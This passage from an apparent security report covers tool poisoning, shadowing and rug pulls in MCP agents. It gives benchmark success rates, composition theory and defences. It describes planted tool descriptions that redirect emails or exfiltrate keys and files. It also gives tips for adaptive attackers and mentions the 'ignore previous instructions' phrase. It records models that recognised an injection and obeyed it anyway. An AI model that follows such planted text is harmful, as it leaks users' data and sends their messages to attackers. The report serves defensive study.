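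ETDI is also meant to cover changes to a tool whose description stays the same. The signed definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests a service accepts and the answers it returns. If the supplier adds an input or changes the form of the answers, the hash changes and the user has to approve a new version. But many harmful changes don't affect the contract. For example, an email service can start sending hidden copies while still accepting the same requests and returning the same confirmation.

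In one of the paper's examples, a user approves version 1.0 of a wallpaper tool. The supplier later changes the tool's code to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds, but keeps the version number. If the supplier keeps sending the old signed definition with the old contract, every comparison in the procedure succeeds. Stopping the theft would require a limit on what the program can do, such as a sandbox that blocks access to the documents folder. ETDI uses permissions from OAuth, a common standard for granting applications access to online accounts, and those don't by themselves prevent a local program from reading files.

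Bhatt and colleagues published a demonstration of ETDI, but they analyzed its design rather than testing it against attackers. They acknowledge that suppliers would have to manage their keys securely, that checks would take time, and that the system would need wide adoption to be useful. A host that rejected every unsigned tool today would probably leave its users with few tools, but accepting unsigned tools with a warning would give attackers an easy way around the signatures.

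Repeated approval requests can burden users. Signatures may also make approval prompts less effective, because a user who sees a valid signature from a familiar supplier may read the new description less carefully.

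## How often agents follow planted tool text

When planted text gets past pins and signatures into the shared context, the outcome depends on whether the model follows it. Researchers measure how often this happens with the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the planted instructions. Published rates range from 0 to 100 per cent, partly because models differ greatly and partly because researchers define success differently.

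### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

Later papers often cite *MCPTox*, an August 2025 benchmark, for its finding that planted text succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. *MCPTox* has 1,348 test cases built around 353 tools from 45 live MCP servers. Each case pairs an ordinary request with one poisoned tool. Language models drafted the cases from examples, and the researchers checked by hand that a real tool on the same server could carry out the harmful step.

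For each case, they put the poisoned tool's description in the model's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), alongside the server's real tools. They then gave the model the user's request and recorded the tool call it proposed.

Every case tests shadowing, and the cases follow three templates:

| Example of a user's request | What the planted text demands | Cases | Average success |
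|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me the time (the poisoned tool's supposed function) | Read a private login key first | 224 | 36.7% |
| Create a file | Read the login key first, as a security check | 548 | 26.7% |
| Send an email | Replace the recipient with the attacker's address | 725 | 46.7% |

The counts add up to 1,497, not the stated 1,348, so they are only a rough guide to the mix. The high rate for changed recipients fits Li and Gao's tests on four hosts, where models changed an argument more readily than they made an extra call.

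The researchers counted a success only if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the planted instructions. They counted calls to the poisoned tool itself as failures because those are easier to notice. Such calls made up 18.9 per cent of all failures, and the researchers considered them risky too, since the planted text had still influenced the model. But the scoring also favours the attacker by counting a proposed call as a success even if it didn't run, when a user might have stopped some of these calls at an approval dialog.

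Across 20 settings (16 models, four of them tested with and without step-by-step reasoning), the agent misused a legitimate tool in an average of 36.5 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 came close to o1-mini, at 70.9 and 70.2 per cent. The lowest rate was 5.1 per cent, for Qwen3-14B with reasoning turned off.

The model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in less than 3 per cent of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model carried on with the user's request, which doesn't mean that it had recognised the planted text as an attack. The researchers suggest that safety training targets harmful content, while these attacks use a trusted tool in an ordinary way.

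The researchers also tried adding an "important" tag or a command to ignore previous instructions. Neither changed the average much, but the tag cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate for changed arguments from 47.7 to 6.4 per cent, while the command raised it to 53.7 per cent. A benchmark that used only tagged text would have greatly underestimated how often this model follows planted text without the tag.

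### Tests on complete applications

*MCPTox* varied the model and kept the surrounding software the same. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, tested three hosts that each ran a different model or set of models. A difference between two hosts could therefore come from the software, the model or both. They ran each of 17 attacks 15 times and used a language model to judge the outcomes. In the February 2026 version, the results for shadowing and rug pulls were as follows:

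| Attack | Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI with GPT-4.1 | Cursor with default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Rug pull | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |

Unlike the email experiment in Cursor, the shadowing test requires the tool with the malicious description to run. The user's prompt has the agent call a legitimate verification tool and then this second tool, whose description leads to a change in the verified result. Yang and colleagues attribute Cursor's low rate to a limit on repeated or sequential tool calls within one turn, although their results table records the other 14 runs as refusals. If their explanation is right, the 6.7 per cent rate is weak evidence about whether Cursor's model would follow a planted description.

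In the rug-pull test, the server behaved normally at first and then began to extract data. The high rates suggest that the hosts rarely detected the change after connecting. The researchers also report 100 per cent success for "tool poisoning" on all three hosts. In that test, the attacker wrote a description that closely matched the user's request so that the agent would choose the attacker's tool. This report treats that as competition between tools.

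*MCPXKIT* mainly varied the attack, running each one ten times. Shadowing and rug pulls each succeeded eight times, but the paper doesn't name the model or host behind these results. Because ten runs are so few, eight successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, by a standard calculation. In a separate comparison, shadowing succeeded in eight of ten runs against a weather tool and seven of ten against a tool that fetches web pages.

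The same researchers score attacks on "efficacy", giving shadowing 7.79 out of 10 and rug pulls 1.67. The two attacks had equal success rates, so the gap comes entirely from other ratings. They rated shadowing as having lasting effects and needing no separate trigger, and rug pulls as having only immediate effects and needing an indirect trigger or the user's confirmation. Those ratings are debatable. For example, the sleeper server in the WhatsApp experiment would remain harmful for as long as the user kept it installed.

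Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, set out to compare applications while keeping the model the same. In November 2025 they tested Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow. They used four kinds of poisoned tool, designed to make the agent read sensitive files, log its tool use, create a phishing link or run code from elsewhere. The first was a version of Invariant Labs' `add` tool with the extra `sidenote` field. They didn't test rug pulls or report shadowing as a separate category.

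Five of the seven applications did no static validation, which checks a tool's description for suspicious content before it reaches the model. Users had to scroll sideways to read long values in the approval dialogs of Claude Desktop and Cline, much as in Willison's example from Cursor.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their study can't fully support this because they didn't keep the model constant. They say that only Gemini CLI used a different model, but their list of set-ups also shows Cursor choosing among several models, Cline running a second model and Langflow running Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

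### Results for models from 2026

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and the other called OpenAI's interface directly. The agent had access to a malicious server and a legitimate one. The legitimate server's five tools could read, write and list files and send web requests. A file in the agent's workspace contained a made-up secret, and most of the attacks were designed to make the agent send it to an address the researchers controlled.

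This design let the researchers check what actually happened as well as what the model proposed. They counted a success if the agent made a call that carried out the planted request, or if their own web server received a request from it. By this measure, 22.9 per cent of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict were successful attacks. The differences between models were enormous:

| Model | Attack success rate |
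|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Some of these models refuse far more often than those in *MCPTox*. In 530 runs with a verdict, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 17 times in 530. But a model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call. A monitor that looked only for such warnings in the model's messages would have wrongly classed those four runs as safe.

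Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, but the researchers excluded dozens of its runs that the provider's content filter blocked before the model produced any output. Counting these as successful attacks would raise its rate to 13.5 per cent, although a blocked run doesn't help the attacker. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't measure how well each model completed the tasks without an attack. A model that often fails to make working tool calls would look safe in this test.

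They found no framework that deliberately checked descriptions for planted instructions. In nine of the twelve set-ups, the overall rates were between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6 per cent, because it rejected tools with duplicate names, which stopped 14 of the scenarios before the model was involved. AG2's was only 4.6 per cent because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required. The rate was highest in smolagents, at 34.4 per cent. There, the model writes code and sees tools as Python objects, which may make it harder for the model to recognise planted text as an attack.

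Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the model matters most, while Huang and colleagues give more weight to the application. Both could be right, because a framework is only one part of a finished application, which adds its own instructions, checks and approval dialogs. Frameworks also matter more for some models than the overall rates suggest. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups.

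The study found a success rate of 13.9 per cent for a category called "semantic shadowing". The researchers also wrote text that told the agent to send a secret with a named legitimate tool, which fits this report's definition of shadowing at least as well, but they don't report a separate rate for it. They list rug pulls as an attack type but don't include them in their results by type.

Requests to the researchers' web server better indicate how often the agent misused someone else's tool, because only the legitimate server's web tools could reach that server. It recorded a request in 742 successful attacks, about 8 per cent of all combinations with a verdict. This count leaves out attacks that only made the agent read a file.

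### Whether more capable models are easier to exploit

*MCPTox* reports that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. The main evidence comes from comparing Qwen3 models of different sizes, and with reasoning turned on or off.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
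| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Turning reasoning on raised the rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. This makes sense because a rule such as "before any file operation, read this key" only works if the model connects it with the user's request and plans an extra step, and a model that answers immediately may never make that connection.

The evidence on model size is much weaker. The 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one, but the 14-billion model was less vulnerable than either, and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. Comparisons between different companies' models don't help much either. Phi-4, a fairly small model, followed planted text about twice as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

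*Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a paper from November, still cites the claim as a finding of the earlier benchmark. Shaikh and Montaruli also warn that models may become more susceptible as they get better at following instructions, but their results for Anthropic's models suggest the opposite. The three newest models all had rates below 2 per cent, compared with 12.5 and 14.5 per cent for the previous generation.

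Mistral's models do fit the claim. Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as the older Mistral Large 2, and more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. Overall, newer and larger models aren't reliably safer or less safe. Shaikh and Montaruli think the differences most likely come from how much each company invests in training its models to resist such attacks, but they didn't test this.

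This suggests a narrower claim, that capability helps a model carry out a complicated planted instruction but doesn't determine whether the model will try. A weak model may escape an attack because it can't follow the steps, as happened with some of the helper tools in *Les Dissonances*. A strong model lacks that accidental protection, but with suitable training it may recognise the instruction and refuse. The 2025 results are consistent with this if few models at the time had been trained to resist poisoned descriptions, but neither study measured capability and training separately.

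### Why the rates can't be combined

DeepSeek-R1 followed planted text in 70.9 per cent of cases in *MCPTox* and 3.6 per cent in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The tests differed in several ways, and the model's version or the way it connected to its tools may have differed too.

One difference is how the studies define success. In about half of Shaikh and Montaruli's successful attacks (1,067 of 2,113), the agent put the researchers' address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. *MCPTox* would normally count such a call as a failure, because it requires the agent to misuse a legitimate tool. But it accepts a call that the model has only proposed, while Shaikh and Montaruli require evidence that the agent made the call.

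The attacker's goal also matters. Nearly half of the cases in *MCPTox* only required the model to change an argument in a call the user had requested. Shaikh and Montaruli mostly tested whether an agent would send out a secret, which is more suspicious during an unrelated task. The agents also had different tools. An agent can't redirect an email if it has no email tool, and an agent with a general web tool can easily send data anywhere.

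Even a single study's overall rate depends on which models and attacks the researchers included. Shaikh and Montaruli's rate rises from 22.9 to 29.4 per cent when Anthropic's five models are excluded. Their rates for different attacks ranged from zero for instructions hidden in invisible characters to 51.9 per cent for a category called "parameter binding". A company would learn more about its own risk from testing its actual host, model and tools than from any published average.

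Comparisons within a study are more reliable. When researchers test several models with the same texts and tools and score them the same way, a large gap probably reflects a real difference between the models under those conditions. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Amazon Nova Pro is far too large to be due to chance. When the full experiment was run twice, 93.5 per cent of the combinations gave the same result both times. Differences of a few percentage points are less certain, especially in studies with ten or fifteen runs per attack.

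### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A benchmark gives every model the same prepared texts, but an attacker can keep rewriting a tool description until it works. A successful test therefore shows that the attack is possible on that system, but a low success rate doesn't rule it out, because another text might still work.

An attacker also doesn't need a high average success rate, because they can choose the text that works best. Shaikh and Montaruli found that text in Chinese or German, presented as a mandatory compliance step, succeeded in 66.0 per cent of cases, almost three times the overall rate. An attacker who had read the paper would start with that kind of text and test it on a private copy of the target's setup. They could also reuse the few attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.8, even though hundreds of others failed.

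*MCPTox* used texts from general templates and didn't tune them to any particular model or defence. It names automated, adaptive attacks as an important next step. Tuning made a large difference in research on tool selection, where ToolHijacker's optimised descriptions did far better than hand-written ones. Shaikh and Montaruli cite another system, AdapTools, which adapts both its prompts and its choice of tools and had 2.13 times the success rate of fixed attacks. AdapTools deals with prompt injection more generally, so that ratio may not hold for poisoned descriptions.

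Published test sets also become less informative over time, because developers can train models on them or on similar examples. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that their scenarios come from known techniques, so a low rate may partly reflect familiarity with those techniques. A model might ignore planted text that uses the usual false story about a mail proxy but follow text that uses a new one about tax rules. Testing this would require attacks that the developers hadn't seen, ideally written by people who could revise them after each refusal.

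Even a low success rate per request can add up, because a planted description is in the context whenever the tool is loaded. If a text works on 1 per cent of relevant requests and each request is an independent chance, the probability that it works at least once in 100 requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real requests aren't independent, and a text that fails once against a model may fail every time. But an assistant that sends dozens of emails a day gives the attacker many more chances than a benchmark that tries each case once.

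## Why a tool's safety depends on the tools installed beside it

Success rates show how often planted text works, but they leave open whether more careful testing of each tool would solve the problem. Suppose a company tests `send_email` thoroughly, finds no fault, and installs it next to `add`. The agent may still send Dana's email to an attacker, for reasons that come down to three premises:

1. The model's next call can depend on everything in the shared context: the user's request, every tool's description and every earlier result.
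2. Some of that text comes from people who have no authority over the tool the model is about to call.
3. That tool carries out the call without knowing whose text prompted it.

If all three are true, tool B can pass every test alone and still do harm beside tool A.

### The argument applied to `send_email` and `add`

The first premise treats the agent's choice as a function:

next call = π(*q*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ)

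Here *q* is the user's request, the *d*s are the descriptions of the *n* installed tools, the *r*s are the results so far, and π is the planning model, as before. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, similarly define an agent as a policy that maps a context to the next action. Real models choose partly at random, but Franco and Gershenson point out that the random choices can be treated as another input.

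Suppose the user asks the agent to email the figure 1,625 to Dana. Only one input to π differs between the last two rows:

| Installed tools | What the model reads about `add` | Recipient the model may enter |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` alone | Nothing | Dana |
| `send_email` and `add` | "Add two numbers" | Dana |
| `send_email` and `add` | The false rule about mail proxies | The attacker |

Someone who tests `send_email` alone sees only the result in the first row. The tool's code, description and permissions are the same in all three rows, so more tests of it alone wouldn't reveal the result in the third. `add` would also pass a test on its own, because its sums would be correct and the planted rule would have no email tool to act on. A person could spot the rule by reading `add`'s description.

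The second premise holds whenever a user combines tools from different suppliers, and even with one supplier if a tool returns text from strangers, as the WhatsApp server did. The third holds because a call to `send_email` doesn't record which sentence in the context led the model to choose that recipient.

This argument shows only that harm is possible, which Invariant Labs' email experiment confirms. The success rates indicate how likely harm is on particular systems. Some defensive architectures work by making one of the argument's premises false.

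### Why a list of approved tools can't be exact

Franco and Gershenson prove that, for agents that send each other messages, testing them one at a time cannot produce an exactly correct list of those that are safe to combine. If we assume a model that follows planted text, the proof also works for tools, so a registry cannot produce such a list by testing each tool separately.

A list of individually approved tools can't always allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. Suppose there are two honest email tools, `mail_1` and `mail_2`, and two calculators. The first calculator's description contains a false rule that diverts mail sent with `mail_1`, and the second's contains a similar rule about `mail_2`. The first calculator is harmless beside `mail_2`, because its rule refers to a tool that isn't installed, so the list has to include the first calculator and `mail_2`. For the same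 reason, it has to include the second calculator and `mail_1`. The list then also allows the first calculator to be installed with `mail_1`, and that pair diverts mail.

The proof shows that no list can be perfect, but a list can still be useful. A registry could reject both calculators without depriving users of anything they need. Excluding some harmless combinations matters little when the excluded tools have no good reason to contain the text in question. It matters much more when every tool involved is honest and useful.

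Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives an even smaller example of that harder case, in which two capabilities are each safe alone but together make a forbidden outcome possible. If one tool reads confidential files and another sends messages outside the company, that outcome might be a leak. Spera admits that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. His company has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, so the paper's claims about their practical value deserve some caution.

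Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call a similar failure "permission laundering". An agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent has permission for each step, so it passes every check, but nobody gave permission for the document's contents to leave the company. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) traces this type of problem to authorising each call separately.

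### The arithmetic of testing combinations

Since a tool's effect depends on the tools installed beside it, a tester might try every pair. The order matters, because `add` can change how the agent uses `send_email` even if `send_email` doesn't change how it uses `add`. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, which is 380 for 20 tools. A 21st tool adds 40 more, since it could affect, or be affected by, each of the existing 20.

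These figures count pairs, and each pair would need many test runs. With ten requests per pair and five runs per request, testing 20 tools would take 19,000 runs. If a supplier then updated one tool, 38 pairs would need retesting.

Testing tools in pairs might not be enough, because some harmful combinations have three or more parts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a company that runs the same agent on developers' laptops and in its cloud systems. An add-on contains a dormant rule to delete everything the agent can reach when a certain combination of topics appears. Months later, an email contains that combination. Agents without the right permissions can do little damage, but those with cloud credentials can delete data and perhaps the backups. Testing the add-on with the cloud tools would not reveal the danger unless the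 test included that combination of topics.

That scenario is hypothetical. Matsuoka found experiments or incidents for its individual parts, but no public case up to 5 August 2026 that combined them all. Its main use here is to show how a combination could get past a test of every pair.

Twenty tools have just over a million possible subsets, and each additional tool doubles that number, so a registry can't test them all. A user or employer only needs to test the set they use. Loading all 20 tools at once tests many interactions together, but they would still have to choose the right requests. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that failures often come from unconstrained combinations of tools and can be hard to foresee.

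Adding servers also adds suppliers whose text can affect `send_email`. As an illustration, suppose each of 20 servers independently had a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent. With five servers it would be about 5 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement, and an established company and an unknown developer surely don't present the same risk.

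The independence assumption is doubtful too. Servers may share a publisher, a hosting company or a software package, so one stolen account could turn several hostile at once. This clustering reduces the chance that at least one server turns hostile. If all 20 always turned together, the chance would be only 1 per cent, although the user would then face 20 hostile servers. The chance would be highest, at 20 per cent, if no two ever turned hostile in the same year. So 18 per cent is close to the worst case under the other assumptions. For an attack to succeed, the model also has to follow the hostile server's text.

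### Noninterference

Computer scientists were studying how one part of a system can affect another long before language models existed. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a property called noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees.

They define this by deleting commands. Let *w* be any sequence of commands that users give the system, and let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. The first group doesn't interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*,

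what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after *P*(*w*)

Suppose the first group can create, edit and delete a file. If the group's commands don't interfere with *u*, nothing the group does to the file changes what *u* reads. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system will always report to *u* that it doesn't exist. Noninterference became a formal basis for military systems that handle information at several levels of secrecy, according to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked.

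Under the same definition, tool A doesn't interfere with tool B if removing all of A's text from the context never changes the calls that B receives. The earlier test for shadowing is weaker because it replaces A's description with a plain one and tries only a sample of requests, while noninterference has to hold for every request and every text A could supply. The usual worry in military systems was that secrets would reach people without clearance, whereas the first worry in shadowing is that untrusted text will affect calls to other tools.

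### Secure parts that leak when joined

Two systems that each satisfy a security property can fail to satisfy it when connected. Daryl McCullough studied this problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). A later report he co-wrote, *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), includes an example.

System A can receive and send secret messages at any time. At some point it publicly announces "stop" and then whether the total number of secret messages so far, sent and received, was odd or even. An outsider who hears "odd" learns nothing about the incoming messages, because A may have sent an extra message that changed the count. System B works the same way, except that it receives the "stop" instead of announcing it. Each system is secure on its own, meaning that its public announcements are consistent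 with any sequence of secret inputs.

When the two systems are connected, each system's outgoing secret messages go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both systems count every message between them. If no secret message arrives from outside, the two counts match and both systems announce the same word, so if A announces "odd" and B announces "even", the outsider knows that someone else has sent a secret message. Each system's outgoing messages used to conceal its incoming ones, but they no longer do because the other system counts them too.

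This leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues warn that connecting several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one. More recent software has a similar problem. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that several practical programming tools enforce a form of noninterference that can fail when two individually secure programs run in parallel.

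Some security properties survive composition, although the one in the example doesn't. That property, deducibility security, is a version of noninterference for systems whose behaviour isn't fully determined by their inputs. McCullough developed a stricter property, restrictiveness, and his *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes how connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. For the deterministic systems that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property. So for any guarantee about a single part, it matters whether the guarantee survives connection to other parts.

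### What carries over to a language model

The method of comparison and the warning about guarantees for single parts also apply to agents. But the theorems don't apply directly, because they concern systems with fully specified states and transitions. A model's weights determine how it processes a context, but nobody has a usable specification of which sentences will change which tool calls. A developer therefore can't prove that a model is restrictive in the way McCullough proved it for simple machines.

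The failure also happens in a different place. McCullough's two systems are connected by a channel, and the result is surprising because both satisfy noninterference before they are connected. `send_email` and `add` have no channel between them, and the email server might satisfy noninterference. They are connected only through the model, which never satisfied it. McCullough's example is therefore a useful analogy for the three-premise argument, but not a proof of it.

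Noninterference is also too strict for a useful agent. In the original example, the user wants the agent to add two numbers and email the total. Removing the result of `add` would change the email, so `add` interferes with `send_email`, as the user intended. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. Noninterference would forbid this even though the user wants it.

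His alternative, relative security, compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it reveals nothing that the reference agent couldn't also reveal. If an attacker's email tells the calendar assistant to send the user's availability, doing so doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same information. If the email also asks for a password reset code, sending the code is a leak, because the reference agent would never send it.

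The idea fits the `add` example. A reference agent would email 1,625 to Dana, so the total is acceptable but the attacker's address isn't. However, Dongol's proofs don't cover this example, because they exclude tool poisoning and require a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. An ordinary agent has no such plan to compare against, because the model chooses each call as it goes.

Researchers can still prove properties of the software around the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), for instance, proves a form of noninterference for every agent a developer can write in its formal language. Such a proof doesn't depend on the model's good judgement, which is probably why this approach has progressed further than attempts to verify models.

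### Could we vet each tool separately?

One objection is that only `add` is at fault in the email experiment, so if registries and users reject every bad tool, the remaining ones should be safe together.

This is right about `add`, which careful vetting would have caught. But some combinations are dangerous even when every tool does what its description says. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers discussed this in a March 2026 post about annotations, which are optional labels a server can use to declare, for example, that a tool only reads data. They wrote that `search_emails` "isn't safe or dangerous on its own", because its risk depends on the agent's other tools.

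The post uses what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can use the other two to steal data. `search_emails` provides the first two, since an inbox contains both the user's private messages and messages from strangers. Without a way to send anything out, an agent that reads a malicious email can mislead the user but can't forward the inbox. Adding a non-malicious `send_email` tool provides the third, so a malicious email could then get the agent to forward private messages to the attacker.

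A reviewer who examined either tool alone would find nothing to reject. Because `search_emails` changes nothing, the server could truthfully label it as read-only, and some hosts might then run it without asking the user. The danger comes from what the tool reads, which the label doesn't describe.

Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The maintainers consider the code tool the crucial part of that attack, whether it comes from an MCP server or is built into the host. They conclude that the risk is a property of the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. But they note that most hosts still treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it, and make no further distinctions.

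The objection is about who is to blame, which is a separate question from whether a tool is safe. We can blame the publisher of `add` for the diverted email, but we still can't vouch for `send_email` without knowing whether `add` is installed. With `search_emails`, the person to blame may be a stranger who has published no tools. Tools can also interfere with each other when nobody is attacking.

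### Would a robust enough model solve it?

The first premise would be harmless if a model never let one supplier's text improperly affect another supplier's tool. This is the most promising objection in principle, and the low rates for some 2026 models show that training can help greatly.

Ignoring all instructions in tool text would make the model discard useful ones, and it would still be exposed to harmful text that contains no instructions. The model would have to judge which parts of each call each tool supplier is entitled to influence, and whether each supplier's claims are true. The context may not contain enough information to check those claims, however capable the model is.

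Confirming that a model is robust is also hard. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Franco and Gershenson show why testing can't, in general, confirm robustness. Even with strict limits on memory and running time, a tester who can only run an agent may have to try every context it could reach. If a context had ten entries with 100 possible values each, that would be about 10²⁰ contexts. In the worst case, the problem remains hard even if the tester can read the agent's internal description.

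These are worst-case results about agents that the researchers designed to be hard to check, so ordinary agents may be easier. The researchers also say that safe agents may be possible, and that only complete verification is out of reach. A company can reasonably rely on a model that has resisted many varied attacks, as long as it treats this as evidence about that model and not about the tools. If the company switches to a cheaper model, `send_email` is exposed again even though the tool is the same.

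### What a confirmation can catch

The third premise is that `send_email` receives no record of whose text prompted a call. The user knows what they asked for, so asking them to confirm each call can make up for this when the dialog shows the whole recipient field and they know Dana's address.

User approval works only if it covers exactly what the host then sends. In one of Dongol's examples, a malicious email tells the model to send the private data of a user, Alice. Alice then approves a reply, but the system treats this as permission for the next message, whatever it contains. The model sends her private data before the reply goes out. That message uses up her approval, so the system blocks the real reply.

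If Alice approves the exact contents of the message, the system blocks the private data unless it matches her reply. An attacker who can see when messages are sent may still learn whether the two were the same. This leak is very small and hardly matters for most users, and approving exact contents is clearly better than approving a tool.

Users also need to know the right value to spot a wrong one. Someone can recognise a colleague's address, but probably not a supplier's bank account number or the correct setting for a database. Approving each call separately also doesn't guarantee a good outcome overall. In the example from *ChainCaps*, a user might sensibly approve reading the document and later approve sending a summary, forgetting that the summary contains confidential figures.

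Many agents don't ask the user to confirm their actions. The protocol's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, but a sandbox doesn't stop a trusted email tool from sending a message to the wrong person.

### How this differs from ordinary plug-ins

The last objection is that none of this is unique to AI agents. Browser extensions can break one another, and a program can fail because two of its libraries expect different versions of a third. McCullough's systems didn't contain a language model either.

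A tool's safety depends on which other tools are installed with it. In ordinary software, components usually affect each other through something a developer can identify, such as a shared file, a function or a permission, and the developer can often block that route. But with `send_email` and `add`, the route is the description field, and a developer can't close it without changing how the agent works.

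Agents also make it easier to combine tools. Connecting two ordinary programs normally requires someone to write code that passes data between them, and that person can consider what could go wrong. An agent can pass data between any two tools as soon as a user installs them, so a combination may run for the first time during a real task.

### What we can still guarantee about one tool

These arguments could support the strong claim that no assurance about a single tool is possible. They could also support the weaker claim that assurance about how an agent will use a tool holds only for a particular set of tools and a particular host.

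A tool's safety does not depend entirely on the tools installed beside it. If an employer configures `send_email` to reject every address outside the company, its messages stay inside the company, whatever prompted the call and whichever other tools the user installs. This holds provided none of those tools can change the configuration or use the account's credentials directly. The planted text in `add` could still cause the agent to send a message to the wrong colleague, but not to an outside attacker.

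Guarantees like this are valuable because they don't depend on how the model behaves, but they restrict legitimate calls as well as harmful ones. Preventing an email tool from writing to outsiders keeps it from emailing an attacker, but also from contacting customers. The permission alone can't distinguish legitimate emails from harmful ones, because the difference is what the user wanted.

Any guarantee that the agent will use `send_email` as the user wants is therefore of the weaker kind. It must specify the other tools and their versions, the model, and the host that controls what the model reads and which calls go through. Matsuoka similarly argues that analysis of a model must cover the whole system. Testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave in another application with different tools.

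Even removing a tool can invalidate such a guarantee. If a user has both the trusted `send_email` and a convincing imitation, the agent may always choose the trusted one in testing. If the user then uninstalls the trusted one, the next email goes through the imitation. Spera's framework rules this out because every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe. That is sensible for capabilities, since an agent can't do more with fewer of them, but it doesn't account for how the model chooses between tools.

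## Defences that separate tools from one another

A host that can't be sure every combination of tools is safe can still limit how much one tool affects the agent's use of another. It can keep some suppliers' text away from the model, use a model trained to give such text less weight, or check each call after the model proposes it. Each approach makes the agent somewhat less useful, and the best test results mostly concern harmful content in what tools return rather than in their descriptions.

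### Screening descriptions

A scanner checks each tool description before the model reads it and blocks or flags suspicious ones. MCP-Guard, one of the more elaborate scanners, has three stages, according to Rostamzadeh and colleagues. It starts with a quick check for patterns from known attacks. A small neural network then looks for subtler attacks, and a language model judges any cases that are still uncertain.

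Scanning takes little compute because a host only has to scan each version of a description once. Users also keep every tool that passes. But Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner missed more than half of their attacks, and the models that Wang and colleagues used as reviewers missed nearly all the polished advertisements. Stricter rules catch more attacks but also reject legitimate guidance, such as the calendar's advice about invitations.

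A scanner that reads only descriptions also leaves tool results unchecked. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) recommends treating everything a server returns, from tool definitions to tool responses, as untrusted input. The guidance comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google and IBM. The recommendation is sensible, but even constant scanning would miss a false value in a result, such as a wrong address for Dana.

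### Loading only the tools a task needs

A tool's description can't influence the model if the host never loads it. If the user asks only to send an email, for example, the host could leave out the `add` tool.

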